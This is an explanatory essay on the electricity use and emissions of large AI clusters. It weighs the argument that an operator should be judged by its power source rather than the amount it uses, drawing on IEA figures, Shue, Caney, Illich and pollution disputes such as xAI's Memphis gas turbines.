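# Power Source, Energy Use and the Ethics of Running Large AI Clusters

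## The claim that the source of power matters and not the amount

An AI cluster is a large set of linked processors, in one or more data centres, that trains or runs AI models. The largest clusters use as much electricity as a city, and people disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with that. Some object to the amount. Others make what is called the sourcing argument. They think that the harm comes from burning coal and gas to generate electricity, not from using it, and that the company running a cluster (its operator) should answer for the kind of power it uses and not the amount. Stating this argument precisely takes some physics and arithmetic, because much of the public dispute involves numbers that look alike but measure different things.

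### Power, energy and clusters

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a heater that draws one kilowatt (1,000 watts) for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A cluster site's size is the most power it can draw at any moment, measured in gigawatts, while its energy use over a month or a year is measured in terawatt-hours.

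The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a traditional data centre draws between 10 and 25 megawatts. A large AI centre can exceed 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 households use, and the largest one under construction could match 2 million households. According to the IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households by 2027. Nearly all the electricity servers use becomes heat, so cooling adds heavily to the total.

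Clusters run day and night because training a model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, models in service answer users in every time zone, and the hardware costs too much to leave idle. A data centre therefore cannot easily put off its work until the wind blows or the sun shines, as Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) point out in *The environmental impact of ICT*. This makes it harder to run one on renewable power. The load also fluctuates. The IEA reports that the power draw of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators are installing large batteries.

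Most data centres prefer to connect to the grid, the shared network of power stations, lines and substations that serves a whole region. Because every plant feeds the same network, nobody can trace a given kilowatt-hour from one plant to one customer. An operator's contracts determine whom it pays, but it physically receives the same mix of electricity as its neighbours.

The alternative is on-site generation, in which power plants beside the data centre supply it directly, with or without a grid connection. In the United States, where new grid connections are slow, developers have turned to natural gas. This is an expensive way to get reliable power. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its power demand, so a 1 GW cluster would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW. Satellite images show that about a fifth of the US projects have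 begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to supply data centres by 2030, but says the uncertainty is high.

### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, a figure that Rottenberg and colleagues and many others cite. Its update gives 485 TWh for 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, slightly more than Japan's total electricity use today. In November 2026 the agency projected a similar total of roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

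This is a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025, so data centres used about 1.7% of it (the agency itself gives about 1.5%). Their share is on course to reach about 3% in 2030.

Other estimates differ, mostly because they cover different things. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's 485 TWh with an estimate of 788 TWh from the Energy Institute and S&P Global for the same year. Only the larger estimate includes cryptocurrency mining.

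AI's share of the total is harder to estimate. Data centres also store files, stream video and process payments, often in the same buildings as AI work. Rottenberg and colleagues note that AI and non-AI tasks are increasingly difficult to separate, that companies publish little about what each workload consumes, and that researchers define AI differently. The best available figures come from two kinds of estimate, one based on the servers in use and the other on the chips sold.

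The market research firm Gartner forecasts that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, with servers built for AI taking 31% of it (about 175 TWh), up from roughly 20% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. The AI figure covers only the servers. Gartner counts cooling separately, at 195 TWh, and much of that cooling serves the AI machines. Dividing it in proportion to the servers' electricity use would raise AI's share to nearly half.

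Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the power demand of AI chips by multiplying the number that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking and cooling. This gives about 30 GW. If all those chips ran at full power all year, they would use about 263 TWh, which is best read as an upper limit for those chips. Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2026 AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

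The trend in AI's energy use is clearer than the total. Consumption at data centres devoted mainly to AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. This growth comes even as the energy needed for any given AI task falls by a factor of ten or more each year. A simple text query now uses so little energy that replacing every conventional internet search with one would take less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning at length or working through a long task autonomously can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request, and demand for these uses is growing.

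Because some requests use far more energy than others, the popular "energy per query" figures are also a poor guide to totals. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) simulated Australian universities and found that the most demanding tenth of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical query's energy by the number of prompts people typed missed 70% to 93% of the modelled total.

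### From electricity to emissions

None of these figures gives the damage to the climate. For that one needs the carbon intensity of the electricity: the grams of carbon dioxide that its generation releases per kilowatt-hour, with other greenhouse gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the planet equally. The conversion is a single multiplication:

emissions = energy used × carbon intensity

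A cluster that draws 1 GW continuously uses 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. That electricity would account for about 4.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if it all came from gas plants, at 490 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 0.1 million tonnes if it all came from wind farms, at 11 grams.

Both intensities are assumptions typical of life-cycle studies, and individual plants vary widely around them. Life-cycle figures include building the plant and supplying its fuel, so the figure for wind is not zero. A real cluster would also use somewhat less than 8.76 TWh, since it would not run at full draw every hour.

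Most clusters sit on grids that mix sources, so their intensities fall between those extremes. Two language models of almost the same size show the range. The training of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used 1,287 megawatt-hours on a grid with an intensity of 429 grams, according to the figures that Rottenberg and colleagues collect. That makes about 550 tonnes. BLOOM, a model that an international group of researchers trained in France, where nuclear plants supply most of the power, used 433 megawatt-hours at 57 grams, or about 25 tonnes. (The estimates come from different studies with no common method, and adding BLOOM's cooling and other overheads would bring it to about 30.)

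BLOOM's training used a third of the electricity that GPT-3's did and released about a twentieth of the carbon, because the run was smaller and the grid was cleaner. On GPT-3's grid, BLOOM's training would have released about 186 tonnes, a third of GPT-3's total. The cleaner grid cut that by a further factor of seven and a half.

The 429 and 57 grams are averages over all the power on a grid. The extra power that plants generate in response to a new cluster may be cleaner or dirtier than average, and engineers call its intensity marginal.

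### The sourcing argument

Discussion of AI and the climate already tends to focus on the source of the power. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) describes general agreement that AI worsens climate change when it runs on fossil fuels, which still supply most of the energy that data centres use, and can help when it runs on carbon-free power. According to the paper, the United Nations has urged AI developers to run their data centres entirely on renewable energy by 2030, which would restrict the source of the power but not the amount.

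The sourcing argument turns this habit of thought into a moral claim. It has three premises.

1. Using energy is not wrong in itself. Where it is wrong, the reason is its effects on others.

2. The serious effects on others come from how power stations generate the electricity.

3. An operator can choose clean generation, and its choice changes what power stations generate.

The conclusion is that the right way to judge an operator is by the source of its power and not by the amount.

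The premise about energy use is a moral claim that a kilowatt-hour used to train a model is equivalent to one used to boil a kettle, unless somebody is made worse off. A critic who accepts it can still object to the effects on people through the climate, air pollution or electricity bills. The premise excludes only the objection that using an enormous amount of energy is bad even if nobody is worse off for it.

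The premise about generation is a claim of fact, and whether it is true depends largely on what counts as "serious". People who accept it can grant that data centres hum, take up land and evaporate water, but reply that these troubles are smaller or that operators could avoid them by building elsewhere. Meghan Busse, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, makes roughly this argument in KQED's *Does AI Have to Be Bad News for the Planet?*. She thinks neighbours have some justification for worrying about noise, and has come to believe that data centres do not belong near people. But she expects that better siting could solve many of the local problems, and she considers electricity use the most distinctive thing about AI.

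The premise about choice contains two separate claims. The first is that an operator who wants clean power can get it by building near a clean grid, putting up its own plant, or signing a power purchase agreement (a long contract to buy a plant's output at an agreed price). The second is that choosing clean power reduces the fuel that power stations burn. This doesn't always follow, because an operator might buy the output of a wind farm that would have sold every kilowatt-hour anyway, and the same power stations would then go on burning the same fuel.

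Both claims are meant to connect the harm to the operator. If the damage comes from power generation and the operator has no influence over it, a critic should take the matter up with the utility or the government.

The conclusion has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the amount is irrelevant, so two operators whose power has the same carbon intensity are judged the same even if one uses ten times as much. On the weak reading, the amount matters only through total emissions, which are the energy used multiplied by its carbon intensity, so using more is worse exactly to the extent that the power is dirty.

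The 1 GW gas-fired cluster in the example emits 4.3 million tonnes a year, and a 10 GW cluster that also runs on gas emits 43 million. On the strong reading the two operators are equal, while on the weak reading the larger one is ten times worse. If the 10 GW cluster ran on wind, it would emit just under 1 million tonnes and be better than the 1 GW gas cluster on either reading. The readings would disagree about a wind-powered cluster and the 1 GW gas cluster only if the wind-powered one were more than about 45 times as large. It would then use at least 390 TWh a year, about four-fifths of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. In practice, then, the two readings nearly agree when the power is very clean, but with dirtier power they lead to different verdicts on the same company.

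The choice of reading also affects how one interprets a company's reported emissions. Rottenberg and colleagues record from company reports that Google's emissions rose by 54% between 2019 and 2024, and Microsoft's by 23.4% between 2020 and 2024. These totals cover more than electricity, but a growing company can buy cleaner power every year while its emissions keep rising. That would be an improvement on the strong reading but not on the weak one.

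Busse comes close to holding this view, at least about the climate and over the long run. She told KQED that she is "not that concerned from a climate perspective about anything that uses electricity", though she worries that a rush to build gas plants now would delay the long run by decades. Residents who campaign for moratoriums on new data centres reject the view, citing water, noise, land and strain on the grid. The analysts described by Gui and Dai also reject it in effect, because they expect rapid growth in demand to keep coal and gas plants running.

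## Whether using energy is wrong in itself

The first premise of the sourcing argument is that using energy is not wrong in itself. Some acts do seem wrong even when nobody is worse off. For example, many people think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend who has died. Hardly anyone sees running a washing machine that way. A cluster that draws as much power as a city is a harder case, because some people object to the amount of power before they know where it comes from.

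### Energy as a means to other things

Much of the philosophy that supports the premise is about greenhouse gases and the poor. Henry Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) introduced an influential distinction between emissions that meet vital needs and those that don't. Some economists wanted to cut emissions wherever that was cheapest, for instance through cap-and-trade, in which a government limits total emissions and lets companies trade the permits. Shue worried that this would price people who could afford only fossil fuels out of energy altogether. In his view, someone who drives a sports car for fun should cut back before a family that burns kerosene to cook dinner.

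Neither of them wants the carbon dioxide, though. The family wants a hot meal, and would lose nothing if its stove ran just as well on solar power. This matters because emissions are scarce in a way that energy is not, as Shue (2015) explains in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and stays for centuries, so any limit on warming fixes the total that humanity can ever emit, called the carbon budget. For an even chance of staying within 2°C, the budget is about a trillion tonnes of carbon, counted from 1750. Shue expected the world to use it up by early 2040 if past trends continued. Every tonne that one person emits leaves a tonne less for everyone else. People who emit more than they need to therefore damage the climate and also use up part of the budget that poorer people still need.

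Energy has no such fixed total, since a solar farm in Arizona doesn't reduce the sunlight available in Kenya. Shue can therefore support both strict limits on emissions and greater energy use. He wants fossil fuels replaced everywhere, including in poor countries that "desperately need more energy". In *Climate Justice* (2014) he had argued that a price on carbon is not enough, and that international transfers should temporarily subsidise clean energy and help spread it to people in poverty.

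He does not approve of every use of energy. In the 2015 essay he asks the highest emitters to cut what is inessential, and in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019) he argues that the line between subsistence energy and luxury energy still matters, even though clean energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel. His reason is that helping poor countries to develop still conflicts with controlling the climate. That conflict should ease as power becomes cleaner, so his move from luxury emissions to luxury energy need not mean that he thinks using energy is wrong in itself.

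Simon Caney's *Just Emissions* (2012) explains more fully why emissions matter only for what they make possible. Many activists and philosophers hold that everyone on Earth has an equal right to emit greenhouse gases. Caney favours equality in general but thinks this view applies it to the wrong thing. In his example, one person is allowed to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and another only three-quarters of a tonne, but the state improves the second person's energy efficiency until both get the same amount of energy. The second person has no complaint, because both can do the same things. Solar panels or a nearby wind farm could close the gap just as well. Caney calls two goods narrowly substitutable when they provide the same specific benefit and people can swap one for the other, and he thinks clean energy is often such a substitute for the right to emit.

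He concedes that the swap is sometimes imperfect. Wind is unreliable, some clean sources cost more, and some harm people too, such as those who lose their homes to a new dam. Compensation may make up for drawbacks that fall on the user, but he would rule out a source that harms others seriously enough.

Caney does not extend the argument to energy itself, but it applies there too. People don't want energy for its own sake, any more than they want emissions. They want warm rooms, light, cooked food and answers from a computer, which economists call energy services. Somebody who insulates a house and stays as warm on half the gas has lost nothing. On this view, energy use has no moral weight of its own, so an operator neither does wrong nor achieves anything merely by using more.

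### The charge of ergophobia

That second implication is awkward for some of the premise's strongest supporters, who measure progress by rising energy use. J. Storrs Hall writes in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that the energy available to each American grew by about 2% a year from George Washington's time until the 1970s, then stopped growing. The journalist Ezra Klein, discussing the book's argument in an early 2023 *New York Times* column, puts consumption at 10.8 kilowatts per person in 1979 and 9.2 kilowatts in 2019. If it had kept growing at 2% a year, it would have reached nearly 24 kilowatts by 2019.

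Hall, a computer scientist, thinks this is why flying cars and lunar bases never arrived, and he blames a change in attitudes. He argues that as life grew comfortable, people began to seek status by crusading against threats, many of them exaggerated, and energy became a favourite target. He calls the result an "ergophobic" society, one that holds "the almost inexplicable belief that there is something wrong with using energy".

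If people really held this belief, they would oppose clean energy too, and Hall expects them to. He warned Tamara Winter (2022), in *J. Storrs Hall on getting lost in stagnation*, that once fusion reactors looked like producing useful amounts of power, "the ergophobes will come crawling out of the woodwork". His book also predicts that environmentalists would turn against solar and wind if these proved usable on a large scale. Klein points out that nearly every major American environmental group instead campaigned for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised both heavily. He also thinks the turn to conservation can be explained by poisoned rivers, smog, climate change and dependence on foreign oil. Two environmentalists, Amory Lovins and Paul Ehrlich, did object to cheap energy as such, but they worried about what people would do with it, so their objection was also about effects.

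Benjamin Reinhardt, a self-described "ergophile", takes Klein's side in Works in Progress' *Making energy too cheap to meter*. He thinks ergophobia is common but reasonable, because it grew out of real damage. He claims that the damage is "not fundamental to energy production", and that with enough clean energy people could desalinate seawater, break down waste and pull carbon dioxide back out of the air. His view is very close to the sourcing argument's first premise, but he doesn't defend it against people who disagree. He says only that he must part ways with readers who believe in "an inherent moral valence to energy use".

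The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, has applied the same outlook to AI. In *Unmasking the Fear of AI's Energy Demand*, an essay from about 2024, Ramachandran, Lloyd and Wang compare a forecast that American electric vehicles would use 391 TWh in 2030 with one that American data centres would use 320 to 390 TWh. Governments were encouraging people to buy electric cars, and few commentators worried about charging them. The essay suggests that critics see electric cars as meeting an existing need and helping the climate, and see AI as doing neither.

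Comparing an AI cluster with electric cars that use roughly the same amount of energy helps show whether people object to energy use in itself. If they object to the cluster but welcome the cars, their objection cannot be to the amount of energy. The comparison is much weaker as a defence of AI. An electric car replaces one that burns petrol, so its electricity use avoids emissions elsewhere, but a new cluster may not replace anything. A critic can therefore consistently object to the cluster and not the cars.

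### Illich's threshold

Ivan Illich's *Energy and Equity* (1973) gives the best-known argument that clean power would not settle whether using energy is wrong. Illich, a Catholic priest turned social critic, published the essay in the newspaper *Le Monde*, and it became a short book the following year.

Ivan Illich objects to energy use only above a certain amount of power per person. Below that threshold, he thinks, motors relieve people of drudgery, and a society can use more energy and become more equal at the same time. Above it, "energy grows at the expense of equity". He puts the threshold far above the power available to four-fifths of humanity at the time and far below the power available to any Volkswagen driver.

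His explanation is that a society that runs on large quantities of energy needs planners, engineers and managers to operate its systems, and everybody else has to fit their lives around those systems. As energy use grows, fewer people have a say in how society uses energy, and experts end up in control in both capitalist and socialist countries.

Illich writes that even if clean power were abundant, using it on a massive scale would act on society "like a drug that is physically harmless but psychically enslaving". He also thinks the threshold for social harm is lower than the one for ecological harm, so a country could lose control of its institutions while its air was still fit to breathe. If he is right, an operator that switches from coal to solar reduces pollution but leaves the larger social problem unsolved.

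The threshold rests on one example, the transport of people. Vehicles turn power into speed, and Illich claims that equality declined wherever public transport began to go faster than 15 miles per hour. Where vehicles are fast, clinics move further from patients, roads separate neighbours, and fields end up too far from home for farmers to walk to. People who once reached everything on foot now have to ride, and those who can afford the fastest vehicles save time at everyone else's expense. An industry that has created a need only its own kind of product can meet, whichever company sells it, has what Illich calls a radical monopoly.

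Illich's most famous calculation is that the typical American man devotes 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the hours he works to pay for it, and travels 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles per hour, not much faster than walking. Illich says people in countries without a transport industry get where they want to go using 3% to 8% of their society's time, compared with 28% in America. He argues that neither faster trains nor public ownership would help. Even if everybody could travel free and on equal terms, they would all be equally dependent on the transport industry. He prefers the bicycle, which is three or four times as fast as walking and uses a fifth of the energy.

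Illich's observation about dependence is a good one, and anybody who has lived without a car in a suburb built for cars will recognise it. His threshold is much less well supported. He doesn't derive the figure of 15 miles per hour, admits that there was little research to draw on, and elsewhere speaks well of a transport system with a top speed of 25. His calculation suggests that cars save less time than their owners think, but it doesn't show at what speed the problems begin.

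Norway is an obvious counterexample to the general claim that more energy means less equality once a country has passed the threshold. By Reinhardt's figures, the average Norwegian uses about 23,200 kWh of electricity a year, nearly twice as much as the average American, yet Norway is a stable democracy and one of the most equal countries in the world by income. Illich could reply that income is the wrong measure, and that Norwegians too have arranged their lives around machines they do not control. He may be right, but that reply makes the claim very hard to test.

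### From cars to computers

In a footnote, Illich limits the essay to moving people and remarks that a parallel argument about messages "would require a different line of reasoning". He planned a study of the mail but gave it up to write another book.

Pushing a car of a given shape through the air at a given speed takes roughly as much power now as it did when Illich was writing, so a limit on power is in effect a limit on speed. Computing has no such fixed relation between power and work done. AI tasks need so much less energy each year that the same limit in watts could allow a hundred times as much AI work in two years as it does this year. Any threshold that matters for AI is therefore unlikely to be one of watts per person.

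A defender of Illich could instead appeal to the relative size of operators. Operators buy broadly similar chips, so one with ten times the electrical power can do roughly ten times the computation, and the largest keeps its advantage no matter how efficient the chips become.

The idea of radical monopoly applies even more easily. Illich describes South American countries where people without shoes lost access to schools, jobs and public services, although nobody had conspired with the shoe industry. If employers, schools and government offices came to assume that everybody uses an AI system, people who preferred not to use one would be in much the same position, whether the system ran on coal or solar power.

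His claim that ownership hardly matters is harder to apply to AI. A fast road divides a village whoever owns it, but much of what people fear about AI depends on who owns the clusters. A few companies own the largest ones and decide who can use their models, for what and at what price. A public body could change those terms without using any less power. Capping the power of every cluster would leave the same companies in charge of smaller ones. A cap might help rivals catch up if electricity were what held them back, but the chips in a cluster cost far more than the electricity to run them.

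Illich objects to heavy energy use because it takes away people's time, independence and influence over how their society works. These are effects on others, so he could accept the first premise, that using energy is not wrong in itself. But he would reject the next premise, that the serious effects come from how power stations generate electricity.

### How much energy is enough

Another reason to be suspicious of very large energy use is the idea that some amount of energy is enough. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger, Rao and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much energy it would take to give everyone a decent life in 2050 with the most efficient technology available. A decent life here includes food, housing, a comfortable temperature, health care, schooling, transport, and phones and computers. The total is about 15 gigajoules per person per year,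 counting fuels as well as electricity. That is about 4,250 kWh, or a steady draw of just under half a kilowatt. World energy use would fall to the level of the 1960s, even though there would be three times as many people.

Klein's figure for Americans is 9.2 kilowatts, nearly twenty times as much. It probably counts the energy in fuel before power stations and engines lose much of it as heat, so the real gap is smaller. At the lower figure, a cluster that draws 1 GW all year uses as much energy as about 2 million people would need for a decent life.

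But averaged over the world's population, data centres' energy use is modest. They used 485 TWh in 2025, which is about 59 kWh per person, or 1.4% of the decent-living amount, and AI accounted for only part of that. This average doesn't show who benefits from the energy. The comparison with 2 million people doesn't account for how many people a cluster serves, which may be many more than that.

An estimate of this sort supports the demand that everybody should have at least that much energy, which Shue, Klein and Reinhardt would all endorse. It does not show that using more is wrong, just as a minimum wage does not imply a maximum one. Caney adds that even the minimum cannot be the same for everybody, since some people live in colder places or depend on medical equipment.

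Setting a maximum for energy use, and not just a minimum, requires a further reason. The carbon budget provides one while the energy comes from fossil fuels, because one person's excess uses up what another needs. A shortage of clean power would provide another. Illich's warning about control would be a third, and the only one of these that would still apply if clean power were plentiful.

### Two identical clusters

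To separate these objections, suppose that two operators build identical 1 GW clusters and run the same models for the same users. One cluster gets its electricity from a coal plant. The other is in a desert and runs on solar panels and batteries that aren't connected to any grid, so nobody else could have used the electricity.

At a typical life-cycle intensity of 820 grams per kilowatt-hour, the coal cluster causes about 7.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, as well as soot and sulphur that its neighbours breathe. The desert cluster causes about 0.4 million tonnes at 48 grams per kilowatt-hour, mostly from making its solar panels. To simplify the example, suppose that the panel factories also ran on solar power and that the desert cluster's emissions are zero.

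The problem with the coal cluster is its emissions. Vance, a philosopher at the College of William & Mary, quotes the philosopher John Broome's explanation: "When you cause emissions, they harm other people." Broome concludes that cutting emissions is a duty of justice. Vance points out that this argument would also count against breathing and cooking, which release carbon dioxide but which almost everybody thinks are permissible. Shue's distinction therefore matters for the coal cluster, whose emissions may be excusable if its work is vital but not if its work is frivolous. The desert cluster has no emissions to excuse, even if its work is frivolous.

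It is hard to say what an operator uses up by running a cluster on desert solar power, and so hard to see why doing so would be wrong in itself. Sunlight that falls on sand turns into heat. If it falls on a panel, some of it powers a computer before turning into heat, though the panels are darker than the sand and absorb somewhat more of it. An objector might answer that the wrong lies in the attitude, because building a machine that uses as much energy as a city shows greed or a lack of restraint. That is a serious point about character, but people judge restraint by what something is for and what is given up for it. An operator that built the cluster to search for new antibiotics would show a different character from one that used the same amount of energy to fill the internet with spam.

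The complaint that the cluster is wasteful needs a different answer. Wasting something means using it when it could have done more good elsewhere, and economists call the value of that best alternative its opportunity cost. In the example, the electricity has no alternative use, so its opportunity cost is zero and the operator cannot waste it. The operator can still waste other resources, because the chips, batteries and engineers could have been put to better use, and the panels could have stood near a town and replaced coal power there.

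This last point is a critic's best reply because it challenges the example's assumptions. Power that nobody else could have used is rare, and the panels that produce it are not free. A real operator with a solar contract resembles the desert cluster only to the extent that nobody else would have used its clean power. That depends on how grids work, not on whether using energy is wrong.

The remaining worry is about the distribution of power in society. Since the clusters do identical work, they give their owners the same influence and make their users equally dependent. However serious this worry is, it applies equally to both clusters, and someone who looked only at carbon intensity would miss it.

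A defender of the sourcing argument can reply that this worry, though real, is not about energy. If the operator installed chips that did the same work on a tenth of the electricity, its power bill would fall by 90% but its influence over its users would not change. If it handed the unchanged cluster to a network of public universities, much of the worry would go away even though the cluster used just as much electricity. The reply is a good one, but it limits the argument's conclusion to the operator as a consumer of electricity. The defender has to judge the operator as the owner of a cluster on other grounds.

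## Harms that depend on the power source and harms that do not

The second premise of the sourcing argument is that the serious effects on others come from how power stations generate the electricity. Suppose a cluster switches from gas to wind power and nothing else about it changes. Its carbon dioxide and soot emissions almost disappear. But its cooling fans are as loud as before, its chips took as much energy to make, and its neighbours' electricity bills may not fall. The premise holds only if these remaining harms are small compared with the harms from the emissions.

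### Carbon dioxide and methane

The most detailed estimate of emissions from American data centres comes from a Harvard team and was published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. There was no authoritative public list of the country's hyperscale data centres, the largest class, so the team listed 403 of them and checked each one against satellite images, as Dominici (2026) explains in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*. The researchers could not observe how heavily each site was used, so they modelled several levels of use for the year from May 2024 to April 2025. They then attributed carbon dioxide to each site according to the mix of power plants on its regional grid, using Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on what each plant generates and emits.

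The central estimate is that the 403 sites used 82 TWh, about 1.8% of American electricity, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, roughly as much as Denmark emits. Depending on how hard the sites were running, the figures could range from 68 TWh and 21 million tonnes to 99 TWh and 31 million tonnes. Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the power, with gas at 38% and coal at 15%. Outside experts quoted in WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) thought modelling was reasonable because companies reveal so little about their power use.

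The estimate assigns every kilowatt-hour the average emissions of its region's power plants, whether or not the data centre caused any of those plants to run harder. It gives operators no credit for clean power they have bought under contract. It therefore describes the data centres' share of the grid's emissions, which may differ from how much those emissions would fall if the data centres closed.

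Dividing the emissions by the electricity gives about 314 grams per kilowatt-hour, and EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) compares this with an American average of 348. The largest data centres therefore use slightly cleaner grids than the country as a whole, but carbon intensity varies widely between states. Dominici notes that Wyoming's electricity was more than twice as carbon-intensive as Oregon's. Data centres worldwide emit more per kilowatt-hour than the American ones. United Nations University researchers estimate that they used 448 TWh in 2025 and caused 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, according to WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), which works out at about 420 grams per kilowatt-hour.

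The Harvard team could not separate AI from other computing. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (Alex de Vries-Gao, 2025) tries to do this worldwide and estimates AI's 2025 emissions at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes. It attributes much of the uncertainty to companies' poor disclosure.

The Harvard estimate covers only carbon dioxide, so it leaves out methane, the main component of natural gas, which leaks from wells and pipelines. A modern gas plant burns about 145 grams of methane per kilowatt-hour and releases about 400 grams of carbon dioxide. Alvarez and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that about 2.3% of the gas produced in the United States escapes, or 3.4 grams per kilowatt-hour for this plant. Over a century, a gram of methane warms the planet about 30 times as much as a gram of carbon dioxide, so the leak adds the equivalent of 100 grams of carbon dioxide, a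 quarter of the plant's own emissions. Over 20 years, methane's warming effect is about 80 times that of carbon dioxide, and the leak adds about 70%. Gas supplied about 31 TWh of the power in the Harvard estimate, so counting leaks would add the equivalent of roughly 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, measured over a century.

Emissions of both gases depend almost entirely on the power source, so the premise is right about them. They are also likely to grow. Feldscher (2026), in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, expects the huge sites now under construction to add hundreds of millions of tons in the coming years.

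### Air pollution and the Memphis turbines

Burning coal and gas also produces nitrogen oxides, and coal adds sulphur dioxide and soot. In the air, much of this forms fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. To put a price on the damage, researchers estimate what a plant emits, model where the wind carries it, and count the people who breathe it. They then use medical studies to predict the extra illness and early deaths, and assign a sum of money to each case. Each step adds uncertainty, and early deaths usually make up most of the total cost.

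One such study examined a data centre in northern Virginia that generates its power on site. Fortune (2026) reports that the study estimated the damage to health at $53 million to $99 million a year. American agencies commonly value preventing a death at about $13 million, so this is equivalent to between four and eight early deaths a year. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a regional nonprofit that campaigns for limits on data centres, commissioned the study, so other estimates would be useful for comparison.

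Next 10's *California data center emissions tripled from 2019 to 2023* (2025) summarises a study by University of California, Riverside researchers, who found that the health costs of California's data centres tripled in four years and could reach $266 million a year by 2028. That would be a 72% rise from 2023, so the 2023 figure must have been about $155 million. If both studies are roughly right, one site with its own generators does at least a third as much damage as all of California's data centres together.

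The best-known dispute about such generators concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local grid could supply enough power, and made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025 there were as many as 35. xAI had no air permits for them, and county officials said temporary turbines did not need permits for their first 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In June 2025 the center announced that it intended to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act.

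The following month the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The permit runs until 2 January 2027 and limits their nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year. The dispute then moved a few miles south, to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines to power a second cluster. Mississippi regulators approved 41 permanent turbines there in March 2026. In April the NAACP sued in federal court, alleging that xAI had been running 27 others without a permit.

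The Memphis figures show that fuel alone does not determine how much pollution people breathe. The lawyers estimate that each turbine emitted between 34 and 57 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the permit allows about 6 tons per turbine. All the turbines burn gas, and most of the difference comes from catalysts that clean the exhaust. None of the turbines captures carbon dioxide, so carbon intensity does not distinguish a turbine with a catalyst from one without, even though the one without exposes neighbours to more nitrogen oxides. Climate Power, a campaign group, ranks xAI as the company with the most potential to cause new pollution, according to Changemakr Asia's *This tracker ranks AI data center leaders on emissions*.

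Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, and operators that buy only clean power usually keep them too. Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted* points out that these generators emit fine particles as well as carbon dioxide. They normally run for a few dozen hours a year, mostly for tests. Batteries can replace them during short outages but are still too expensive for outages that last days.

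### Chips, buildings and mines

Making the equipment also causes emissions, and these stay the same whatever powers the cluster. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the emissions from developing Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their count included failed runs and experiments, which used over four-fifths of the computing time. The total was about 4,251 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, of which 172 tonnes, or 4%, came from making the chips.

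That share is small because the electricity was fairly dirty, at 332 grams per kilowatt-hour. The share is much larger for a cluster on clean power. Morrison and colleagues' figures imply that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.25 kilowatts, so a 1 GW cluster would hold about 800,000 chips. Spread over a working life of four years, making them would emit about 90,000 tonnes a year. That is 2% of the total for a cluster on gas, which emits 4.3 million tonnes. On wind power, the electricity emits only about 100,000 tonnes, so making the chips is nearly half the total.

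The chip figure is rough because manufacturers publish little, and it leaves out the buildings, whose concrete and steel add substantial emissions. Microsoft reports that over 90% of its emissions come from its supply chain, which includes construction and hardware, but the share is so high partly because the company counts the clean power it buys as reducing its electricity emissions. Researchers at the RIFS institute in Potsdam argue that accounting standards largely obscured the emissions of digital technologies between 2010 and 2021.

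A defender of the premise can fairly reply that chip factories run mainly on electricity, much of it from coal and gas plants in Taiwan and South Korea. A large part of their emissions therefore also depends on a power source, though not the one the operator chose. Cleaner grids in East Asia would remove that part, but not the gases that escape when factories etch silicon, or the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off when it becomes cement.

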